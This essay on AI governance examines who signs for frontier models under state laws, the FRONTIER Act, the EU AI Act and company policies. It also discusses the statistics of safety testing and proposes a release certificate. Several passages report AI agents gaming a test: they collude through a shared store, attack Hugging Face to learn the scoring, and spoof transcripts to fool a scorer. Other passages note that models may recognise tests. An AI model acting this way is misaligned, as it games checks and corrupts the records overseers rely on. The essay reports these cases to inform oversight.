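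## Who signs for frontier models under later laws, bills and company policies

SB 1047 would have required a senior officer of each developer and an outside auditor to sign. None of the three state laws that followed it requires the officer's signature, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require the auditor's signature.

| Law, bill or agreement | Whose name it requires | What that person vouches for |
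|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody's | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Three contact persons | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | The lead auditor | The results of the yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, for developers above a first size threshold | The lead auditor | The results of the yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers | The lead partner of a licensed verification body | The body's report is accurate and complete |
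| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Someone who signs for the company | The system meets the Act's requirements |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Company leaders | Nothing yet, since they promise future controls |

### California and New York

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include these audits. According to a later Assembly analysis, further amendments exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on false statements and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, which the developer pays.

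A developer can still break this law through carelessness, because the exemption covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a company reports that its tests found no dangerous abilities, but nobody collected one test team's results. The company may believe its report, but a court could find that belief unreasonable. Even then, the executive who approved the report would owe nothing under the law.

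SB 53 makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance of safety problems. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This resembles the direct route to the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created for complaints about accounting. However, nobody has to sign to confirm that they read the reports.

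An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, from the State Senate, required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". This would have been a weak version of the British statement of responsibilities, with no regulator's approval or personal penalty. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not require companies to designate anyone.

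Under the rewritten act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, so a company can meet this requirement without saying anything about safety. A company that submits false information must pay $1,000 a day until it corrects the statement.

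New York may still be able to add a signature requirement through regulation. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already makes chief executives sign cybersecurity certificates. The new office can write rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". If it required a certificate from chief executives, developers would probably argue in court that the legislature had only authorised it to ask for more information.

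### The Illinois auditor

Illinois's law closely resembles the other two except for its audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each audit report to carry "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit". The signed law has the same requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

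The lead auditor vouches for a finding about compliance, which may be little evidence of how safe a model is. Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards only if a model can break into a power station without human help. A new model needs a few hints to do it, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor can truthfully certify that the developer followed its framework, much as a Qualified Person could truthfully certify that contaminated valsartan met its specification.

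The auditor must also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for clear lines of accountability and suggests that companies could appoint a chief AI safety officer. Illinois may lead companies to put a named executive in charge even though it doesn't require that executive to sign anything. A company that gave the job to someone with no authority would risk a critical audit report, and companies must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

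Good auditors may be hard to find, because accountants may not understand AI safety, and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit or depend on the industry for work. The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

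### The signatures in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification body licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months. The U.S. House text requires the body's lead partner to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the body was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. These certifications are not limited to what the partner knows.

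Suppose a developer receives a report on 1 March that its model's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. By 15 March the developer must tell the verification body in writing how it will respond. The body then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the government its own report, with a summary of the findings and the lead partner's name and telephone number. The report does not have to name anyone at the developer.

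The lead partner therefore comes closest to certifying that a model is safe enough. In the signed opinion, the partner judges whether the developer's measures ensure that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's test of acceptable mitigation. An outsider may judge this more honestly than an executive who wants to launch. But the partner cannot block a release, and the bill does not require a new opinion before each release. If the danger is imminent, the body must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

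The bill also protects verification bodies from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. If hackers used a model that a licensed body had approved to destroy $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the property's owners could not sue the body, even if it had deliberately ignored the danger.

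Despite this immunity, the Commerce Department must revoke the verification body's licence if models the body verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the body had identified the problem and the developer failed to follow its advice. The bill also bans knowing misrepresentation, although the fines in that part apply only to developers. A partner who lied in a report to the government might still face prosecution under the general federal law on false statements. The bill gives the immunity to the organisation and does not specifically mention the partner who signs, so a court might have to decide whether the partner is covered too. The bill does not give this immunity to the auditors who do the yearly compliance checks.

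### False statements and prison under the bill

The FRONTIER Act would be easier on careless developers than the state laws are. It would ban inaccurate statements in a developer's report on a new model only if the developer makes them "knowingly". It also makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this adds little because a company that knows its statement is inaccurate will rarely have made it in good faith. The company in the earlier example that forgot to collect one team's results could be liable in California but probably not under this part of the federal bill.

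The bill is stricter about the report that a very large developer sends to the government after each assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report can cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and the clause does not mention whether the developer knew about it. The company pays this penalty too, so an executive who wrote the misleading passage would face none under the clause.

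The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The penalty would apply to a chief executive who told staff to keep a suspended model running, but not for having assured the public, before any order, that the model was safe.

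The FRONTIER Act would also replace much of the state legislation. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. This ban would probably cover a state law that made chief executives certify their companies' safety reports, so Congress would have to enact any revived version of SB 1047's signature requirement. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

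### Signatures and responsibilities in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a signature for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider, the company responsible for the system, to draw up a signed declaration of conformity for each system and keep it for 10 years. The declaration must include the signer's name and job and identify the company they signed for.

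As with medical devices, the company takes responsibility for the declaration, and the article does not specify who must sign. A company could therefore have its head of compliance sign, even if the chief executive decided to launch the product.

The declaration also covers a finished system, and a general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on a frontier model, someone at the firm signs for the tool, but nobody at the model's developer has to sign for the model. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them.

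*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet some of the Act's other duties for the most capable models. Companies that sign the code commit to defining who is responsible for managing serious risks at each level of the organisation, giving those people enough resources, and promoting a healthy attitude to risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a section on each of these commitments.

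This commitment resembles the British Senior Managers Regime more than Sarbanes-Oxley, because it asks companies to allocate responsibility in advance. But a British regulator can fine the senior manager, whereas the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the company. An executive in charge of biological risks would still be easier to question after an accident than a committee with no clear leader.

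### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 includes several measures similar to those in Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Tsetis, the leaders who signed it committed their companies to internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. Listed companies have equivalents of all three for their accounts.

The accord does not make executives personally responsible, because it does not require anyone to certify that the controls work or that a safety report is accurate, and it has no penalty for breaking the promise. The leaders signed in person, but only once, before the promised audits had taken place. A chief executive who certifies accounts has to sign every quarter, after being told of any problems the controls have revealed.

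The signatures may still have some effect. Journalists and shareholders can ask a chief executive why an audit she promised has not happened, and she cannot easily say that someone else made the promise. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that advertised safety controls it did not have. The agency would find it much harder to act against a company that meant to keep its promise and then changed its mind.

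### Who approves a release inside the companies

The leading developers' own policies give the power to approve a release to different people:

| Company and policy | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy as of 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors |
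| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a board committee can delay a launch |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 | An internal governance body | Staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe |

The companies revise these policies often, so details may have changed. Under the first two policies, an investigator would know which executives to question. Under Google DeepMind's, each member of the governance body could say the decision was collective, which is the excuse the British banking commission complained about.

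An approval also differs from a certification because a chief executive can approve a launch without telling anyone outside the company what the tests found or how she checked them. If she records her reasons, the record normally stays inside the company.

State law can make such an approval rule binding. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so if a framework required the chief executive to approve each release in writing, a launch without her approval would break the law. The company could remove the rule, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company that wanted a lasting commitment to personal approval could therefore make one without waiting for legislators, although the law also gives it a reason to leave the rule out.

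### How a stock listing changes what executives sign

Securities law already makes some AI executives sign documents that discuss safety. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are listed companies, so their chief executives and finance chiefs certify every annual and quarterly report. Anthropic's executives will have to do the same if the company completes the share sale it filed for in October 2026.

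Before the listing, the chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign the registration statement, which describes the company to investors. If it contains an important false statement when it takes effect, investors can sue the signatories under section 11 of the Securities Act. An executive can defend herself by proving that she investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. This standard is stricter than "based on my knowledge", because an executive who did not investigate has no defence.

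After the listing, the section 302 and 906 certificates apply to each periodic report. Suppose an AI company's annual report says that it tests every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release, but the company skipped the tests on one model to meet a deadline. If investors would consider the skipped tests important, the report is false. The chief executive could not truthfully certify it if she knew about them, and if she didn't, she would have to explain why the company's disclosure controls had failed.

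But these laws protect investors, so they cover safety only where it affects the value of the shares. A flaw that endangered many people might not be material if the company was unlikely to lose customers or face lawsuits over it. Companies usually publish the detailed safety report on a new model on their websites, and officers do not certify it unless it is part of a securities filing. Lawyers can also reduce the legal risk by writing that the company "may" fail to detect dangerous abilities, which is nearly always true. A developer that stays private avoids the quarterly certificates.

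Even so, a listing may change how safety information moves inside the company. Someone has to decide each quarter whether a bad test result or a near miss belongs in the report, so safety staff will need a way to tell the report's writers about these events. An executive who has to certify that this reporting process works has a reason to find out what the safety team knows.

### Proposals to punish executives or companies

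Tsetis wants penalties for leaders who knowingly release systems with serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he would presumably lose money if executives became too cautious. But he expects personal accountability to build the trust that AI companies need.

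These kinds of misconduct would need different rules. A law against false certificates could apply to an executive who hid problems, as long as it required her to describe them. It would be less useful against an executive who openly released a risky model, since her certificate could be accurate. Underfunding is even harder to judge, because almost every safety team could use more money. A court would need something like the British reasonable steps test to decide how much funding was enough.

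Slabe's proposed corporate offence would punish the company instead, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would have to show that the company developed an AI system and deployed it, internally or publicly, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold.

The offence Slabe proposes would not require a court to decide what an AI system intended. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has suggested treating a company's AI like an employee, so that the company would be held responsible for the AI's crimes. Slabe objects that a court would then have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns in the system's behaviour, which would be difficult and expensive to investigate. Under Diamantis's approach, it would also not matter how careful the company had been, whereas a trial under Slabe's would mostly be about the company's safeguards.

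Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders. Slabe replies that a conviction also damages its officers' careers and reputations, and that a court could order the company to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. He admits that such offences rarely lead to convictions. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that expose officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence kills a worker, so he evidently does not always object to punishing individuals.

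A corporate offence could still encourage executives to sign. Because the company would have to prove that it took precautions, it would want dated records of who reviewed the tests, what they found and why they approved the launch. A signed statement with that information would help a careful company defend itself. Lawyers for a careless company might advise against keeping one unless the law required it, because it would help the prosecution.

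## Whether an executive can truthfully certify a general-purpose model as safe

A dated record of who approved a launch helps a careful company only if its signers told the truth. The public would most like the record to say that the model is safe, but sceptics doubt that any executive could honestly sign that statement.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises:

1. An executive can truthfully certify something only if she has adequate grounds for it.
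2. "Safe", applied to a general-purpose model, covers everything people may do with it, including uses nobody has thought of.
3. No available testing gives adequate grounds for such a broad claim.

If all three are right, no executive can truthfully certify that such a model is safe, however careful she has been.

Taken literally, the first premise is wrong, because a lucky guess can be true. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and accepted its conclusion about the danger of a model automating AI research, but said the evidence in the report did not establish that conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's view of what the model could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An executive who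 had certified the conclusion would have been right, as far as METR could tell. But her readers would have assumed that she had stronger evidence than a survey of 16 colleagues, and American courts treat a sincere opinion as misleading if it lacks the basis readers would expect.

The premise is about honesty, and it holds, but it doesn't require certainty. A structural engineer can certify a bridge as safe without proving that no storm could bring it down.

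The second premise depends on what "safe" means. People call a car safe although they know it may be in a crash, so an executive could say she only meant that the model's risks are acceptable. Even then, she would have to add up the risks over every use, and she doesn't know what the uses are, whereas a carmaker has a fairly good idea of what people do with cars.

An executive cannot truthfully certify a general-purpose model as "safe" without qualification, but she could certify that it is safe for one purpose, such as summarising contracts. That would be honest if the company restricted the model to contracts, or if the certificate made it obvious that she was not vouching for any other use.

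### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 requests at random from the mix that its model will receive after release, and the model gives no dangerous answers. Let p be the true rate of dangerous answers and n the number of trials. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

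(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no dangerous answers, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, it would have seen at least one dangerous answer more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. But a popular model may handle a billion requests, and at 3 in 10,000 it would give 300,000 dangerous answers.

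| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The rule gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate could be zero, but an executive who has only the test results cannot honestly promise a rate below that limit. To lower the limit to one expected failure across all uses, the developer would have to run three times as many trials as there will be uses.

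Computers can run a million trials fairly cheaply, but each answer has to be judged, usually by another model. If that model cannot recognise dangerous chemistry answers, it will miss them in every trial.

The rule also treats all failures alike. Regulators know how to think about a problem as serious as 300,000 answers with bad advice about mixing cleaning products, but even one answer with working instructions for a biological weapon could be unacceptable.

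### What the rule leaves out

The true ceiling is usually higher than the one in the table, because the rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often write a hundred questions and vary the wording of each a hundred times. If the wording makes little difference, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000, and the ceiling is about 3 in 100.

Tests may also miss a whole category of use. Suppose one request in a thousand is of a type the testers never considered, and the model answers half of those dangerously. In a billion requests it would give 500,000 dangerous answers, and the developer would still have a perfect test record.

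The average failure rate over ordinary requests is a very poor guide to the risk from determined misusers, because they do not send random requests. If each of an attacker's attempts has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked and post it online, where others will find it.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report (February 2026), written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". More trials do not solve this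 problem, because a model can pass any number of tests by behaving well whenever it detects one.

After the tests, a customer may fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or combine it with other software, and the original results may no longer apply.

There is some evidence besides sampling. A model that cannot manage undergraduate chemistry is very unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent, and testers can establish that with a few dozen questions. This was a good argument for weaker models, but it gets weaker as models improve, and it fails if a model hides what it can do. Anthropic's argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) therefore starts with the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A developer can also rely on filters, restrictions on access and monitoring after release. All of these help with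 particular dangers, but none justifies a claim about every use, so the third premise still holds too.

### Test records that the agents had altered

The sceptic's case got stronger when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test of the agents' hacking skills in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but a shared software store let them see one another's activity, and roughly 1,200 of them used it as a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

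An executive who relied on those tests would have wrongly assumed that the trials were independent. She would also have underestimated the agents, which worked together to reach several milestones that the investigators thought even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. A developer that tests agents one at a time may therefore learn little about what a thousand of them can do together.

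She might not have been able to trust the records either. The agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found such alterations in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators saw no attempt to fool people, but an altered transcript would still mislead anyone who read it.

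The investigation also shows how much work a proper inquiry can take. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI services, because the transcripts were too long to read without help from AI agents, which were often unreliable. On each of two return visits, OpenAI gave them more data and they substantially revised their report. A chief executive is unlikely to do better by questioning her head of safety two weeks before a launch.

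### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI progress. The company had volunteered a good deal of information, and in a careful public report in August 2026 it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative.

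METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An executive who had read both versions and certified the public one could have defended "Not yet by a factor of 2" as true, since it matched the central estimate. She would have had more trouble certifying that the report left out nothing important, since it omitted how close the estimate was to two and the company's view that the true figure might be higher.

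She could not have solved the problem by finding the right number, because nobody knew it. METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

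Outsiders are in an even weaker position. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The motive is reasonable, but such redactions mean that readers of a certificate on this subject would mostly have to trust the signer.

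### What signers in other industries certify

The sceptical argument rules out certifying that a product is safe, but hardly anyone does this and no established industry requires it. Signers in medicines, company reporting and New York's cybersecurity regime instead certify conformity, disclosure or compliance. They can do so truthfully because lawmakers gave them something they could check.

I think this reply is right, but it proves less than its supporters might hope. A certificate of conformity is useful for medicines because a regulator has already judged the drug to be worth its risks. Even then, it protects patients only from the faults that the specification covers, as the valsartan recalls showed. No regulator has approved a specification for a frontier model, so an AI executive who certified conformity today would be certifying that the model met a specification her own company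 wrote.

### A bounded claim

A developer can fill part of this gap with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the method comes from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Its main advantage for a signer is that she can choose a claim narrow enough to support.

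For example, a developer might claim that for the next six months, one version of its model, offered only through its app, will not give an amateur substantially more help with a biological weapon than textbooks and search engines do. The argument could have four parts. Experts tried for several hundred hours to get such help from the model without its filters, and recorded how far they got. The filters then blocked nearly all the requests that had worked. Staff monitor accounts for repeated attempts and can suspend an account within an hour. The weights are secure enough that an amateur could not steal them and remove the filters.

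The company can describe beforehand how each part could fail, without anyone having to predict what the model will do when a billion people use it. If someone publishes a way past the filters in the second month, the claim loses its support, and everyone can see why.

Anthropic's August report follows this pattern, breaking its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and then listing reasons they might be wrong. An executive could sign for most of the claims separately. She might be confident that expected harm from known problems is low, but much less confident that "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that the company has thought of everything important.

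Safety cases can also miss serious hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although its safety case was supposed to have identified such hazards. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A company that has already announced a launch has a similar reason to treat its safety case as a formality, so someone other than the people who wrote it should look for its flaws.

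### Warheads that nobody test-fires

The directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, sign an assessment of the country's warheads every year, even though the United States stopped testing them explosively in 1992. This looks like a direct counterexample to the sceptic, because senior people sign without the most relevant test when the stakes are extremely high.

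The directors can do so because they have other evidence. Staff take some of the warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing, test the components, and compare computer simulations with data from more than a thousand past explosions. A separate team of experts has to challenge the results. By law, each director must report whether an explosive test is needed to resolve a problem and identify anything that makes an accurate judgement difficult. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must then pass the directors' reports to the President unchanged.

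Since 1968, an American safety standard has required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal handling to be below 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. By the rule of three, showing this by trial would take three billion warheads without an accident. Engineers instead argue from the weapon's design. They fit switches that block the firing signal unless it has a specific pattern, and other parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to go off. They can support such a small number because they understand, part by part, how an accident would have to happen.

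AI developers do not understand their models nearly that well, so the comparison fails. The weapons laboratories also assess old designs that have been detonated successfully, while every new frontier model is a new design. And a weapons laboratory director can take three more months over a doubtful component without losing customers to a competitor.

The form of the directors' assessment does carry over. They describe their evidence, say what they could not determine, and can ask for the one test that would settle the matter, rather than simply choosing between "safe" and "unsafe".

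### Four statements compared

An AI executive could sign several kinds of statement about a release:

| Statement | What makes it false | Evidence the signer needs | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | Unacceptable risk from any use | More than anyone has | Careful people to refuse, and others to sign without thinking |
| "We followed our framework" | A departure from the company's written procedures | Records of each step, and an audit of them | Reliable procedures, but also vague ones |
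| "After the inquiry described, I know of no undisclosed result above our thresholds" | She knows of such a result, or did not make the inquiry | Results from every team and a record of what she asked | Asking questions, but also setting high thresholds |
| "I judge the remaining risk acceptable" | She does not believe it | The results, the objections and her reasons | Taking responsibility, but also talking herself into it |

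Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards if a model breaks into a simulated water-treatment plant in at least 20 percent of attempts. In the official test, the model succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts, or 15 percent. One engineer then gives it better tools, and it succeeds in 11 of 40, or 27.5 percent. Her team calls this an exploratory run and leaves it out of the report. The chief executive releases the model without the extra safeguards.

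The statement that the model is safe was never supportable. If the company's framework requires only the official test, the company could truthfully claim to have followed the framework while leaving the most worrying result undisclosed.

The statement about undisclosed results is false if the chief executive has heard about the exploratory run. If she has not, its truth depends on whether she described her inquiry accurately. It would be false, for example, if she wrote that every team had sent her its unofficial results when she had never asked for them. Even when true, the statement covers only measured results, not the model's real ability. With only 40 attempts, a score of 15 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 30 percent, so the model may be over the threshold whichever run she believes.

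An executive's statement that she judges the risk acceptable is true as long as she believes it. This makes it nearly impossible to disprove and the easiest of the four statements to sign. It is still worth having, because it is the only one besides "safe" that addresses what the public wants to know. Others can check the reasons she gives, and if she has to give them before the launch, she can't invent better ones afterwards.

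The statement about the framework deserves some extra suspicion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, until April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors. An executive who certified in December 2025 that the company was following its framework might have believed it. Whether she was right would depend on whether the framework treated contractors like other users, a detail that a one-line certificate would leave out.

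Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's August report describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model that looks harmless crosses it. This will sometimes be sensible, because the first threshold was crude. But a certificate that refers to "our thresholds" gives little assurance if the company can change them the week before signing.

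Following the framework also does not prove that a company was careful. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs did not have one either, but the court held that common practice was no excuse when a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

### A draft release certificate

A usable certificate would leave out "safe" and combine the other three statements, so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. It could fit on a page:

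> **Release certificate for model version ___, available through ___ from ___**
>
> 1. ___ has confirmed to me that this is the version our staff tested, except for these changes: ___.
> 2. Before signing, I read ___ and questioned ___. I required every test team to send me its worst results, including any it doubted, and a list of tests it did not finish. ___ checked the test records for errors and tampering.
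> 3. The attached report includes every result I know of, after this inquiry, that is above a threshold in our framework of [date].
> 4. As far as I know after this inquiry, the company followed that framework, except in these ways: ___.
> 5. Our evidence does not rule out these dangers: ___.
> 6. These people advised against release or refused to sign, for these reasons: ___.
> 7. I judge the remaining risk to the public acceptable because ___. My financial interest in this release is ___.
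> 8. If I learn that any of this was wrong or is no longer true, I will correct it within three days and state whether the model should stay available.
>
> *Or:* I decline to certify clauses ___ because ___.

Clause 1 ties the certificate to the version that staff tested, so a new version needs a new certificate, or at least a new list of changes.

Clause 2 has no knowledge qualifier because the executive knows what she read and whom she asked. It borrows from SB 1047, which would have made the signing officer describe how she verified compliance. The sentence about tampering might have seemed odd before the Hugging Face investigation. The signer should also say how much any outside reviewers saw, because "independent review" can mean very different things. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their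 review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

**Clause 3** applies the framework as it stood on a fixed date, which should be the day testing began. The company can still adopt a better threshold, but it must also report results against the old one.

**Clause 4** lets the company disclose a departure. If staff find in April that a filter has been off since the previous May, the executive lists it and can still sign the rest.

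She would use Clause 5 to mention that the model may recognise tests, or that nobody tried running a thousand copies together. Lawyers will want to list every danger they can imagine. Limiting the list to five, in order of importance, would make it more useful.

**Clause 6** could name people to the regulator but not to the public. Otherwise staff might keep quiet to avoid the attention.

Clause 7 has her disclose her financial interest because she may gain billions from a launch whose risks fall on other people. I would also want a law to define "acceptable", perhaps using the FRONTIER Act's test of whether the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. Otherwise, each signer can choose her own definition.

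Clause 8 matters more for a model than for a tablet, because people keep discovering what a model can do after its release. A correction should not count as an admission that the original certificate was dishonest, or executives will delay making one. The three-day limit is a guess, but it is long enough to confirm most reports, and a company could restrict the model sooner.

The effect of declining to certify a clause should depend on the clause. If an executive can't certify that the company followed its framework, the company might still release the model once it has published the reason. New York's cybersecurity rule works roughly this way. But if she declines clause 7, she either thinks the risk is unacceptable or doesn't know whether it is, so the release should stop. The company could look for another signer of equal rank, but the first refusal would have to appear in clause 6 of the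 new certificate.

Some of this would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens might help someone misuse the model. METR lets companies redact its reviews but keeps the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. A signer could make the same disclosure about her own report.

A launch certificate also comes too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and one of the models involved was internal. A developer should therefore need one certificate before it uses a powerful model extensively inside the company or runs large numbers of agents with internet access, and another before release.

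### Whether a truthful statement protects anyone

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the certificate has become too weak to matter. The executive now promises only that she made inquiries, is not hiding anything she heard, and feels comfortable, not that the model is safe. Her certificate could be true even if the model then helps someone poison a city's water.

The strength of this objection depends on who knows about the danger. If nobody does, the certificate does nothing. If the executive knows and releases the model anyway, she must either disclose the problem and defend her decision in writing, or lie and risk the penalty. Some executives would do one or the other, but both are harder than staying silent.

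The certificate could help most when someone in the company knows about a problem and the executive does not. This was the case before the Challenger launch, and it may have been at OpenAI too. The company later said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack, and had first gained administrator access to the shared software store on 26 June. It isn't clear from the investigators' report who noticed at the time. If staff did, a rule that every team must report its worst results might have alerted an executive to the problem in June. If the evidence was only in logs that nobody had read, asking staff would not have helped, and someone would have had to search the logs.

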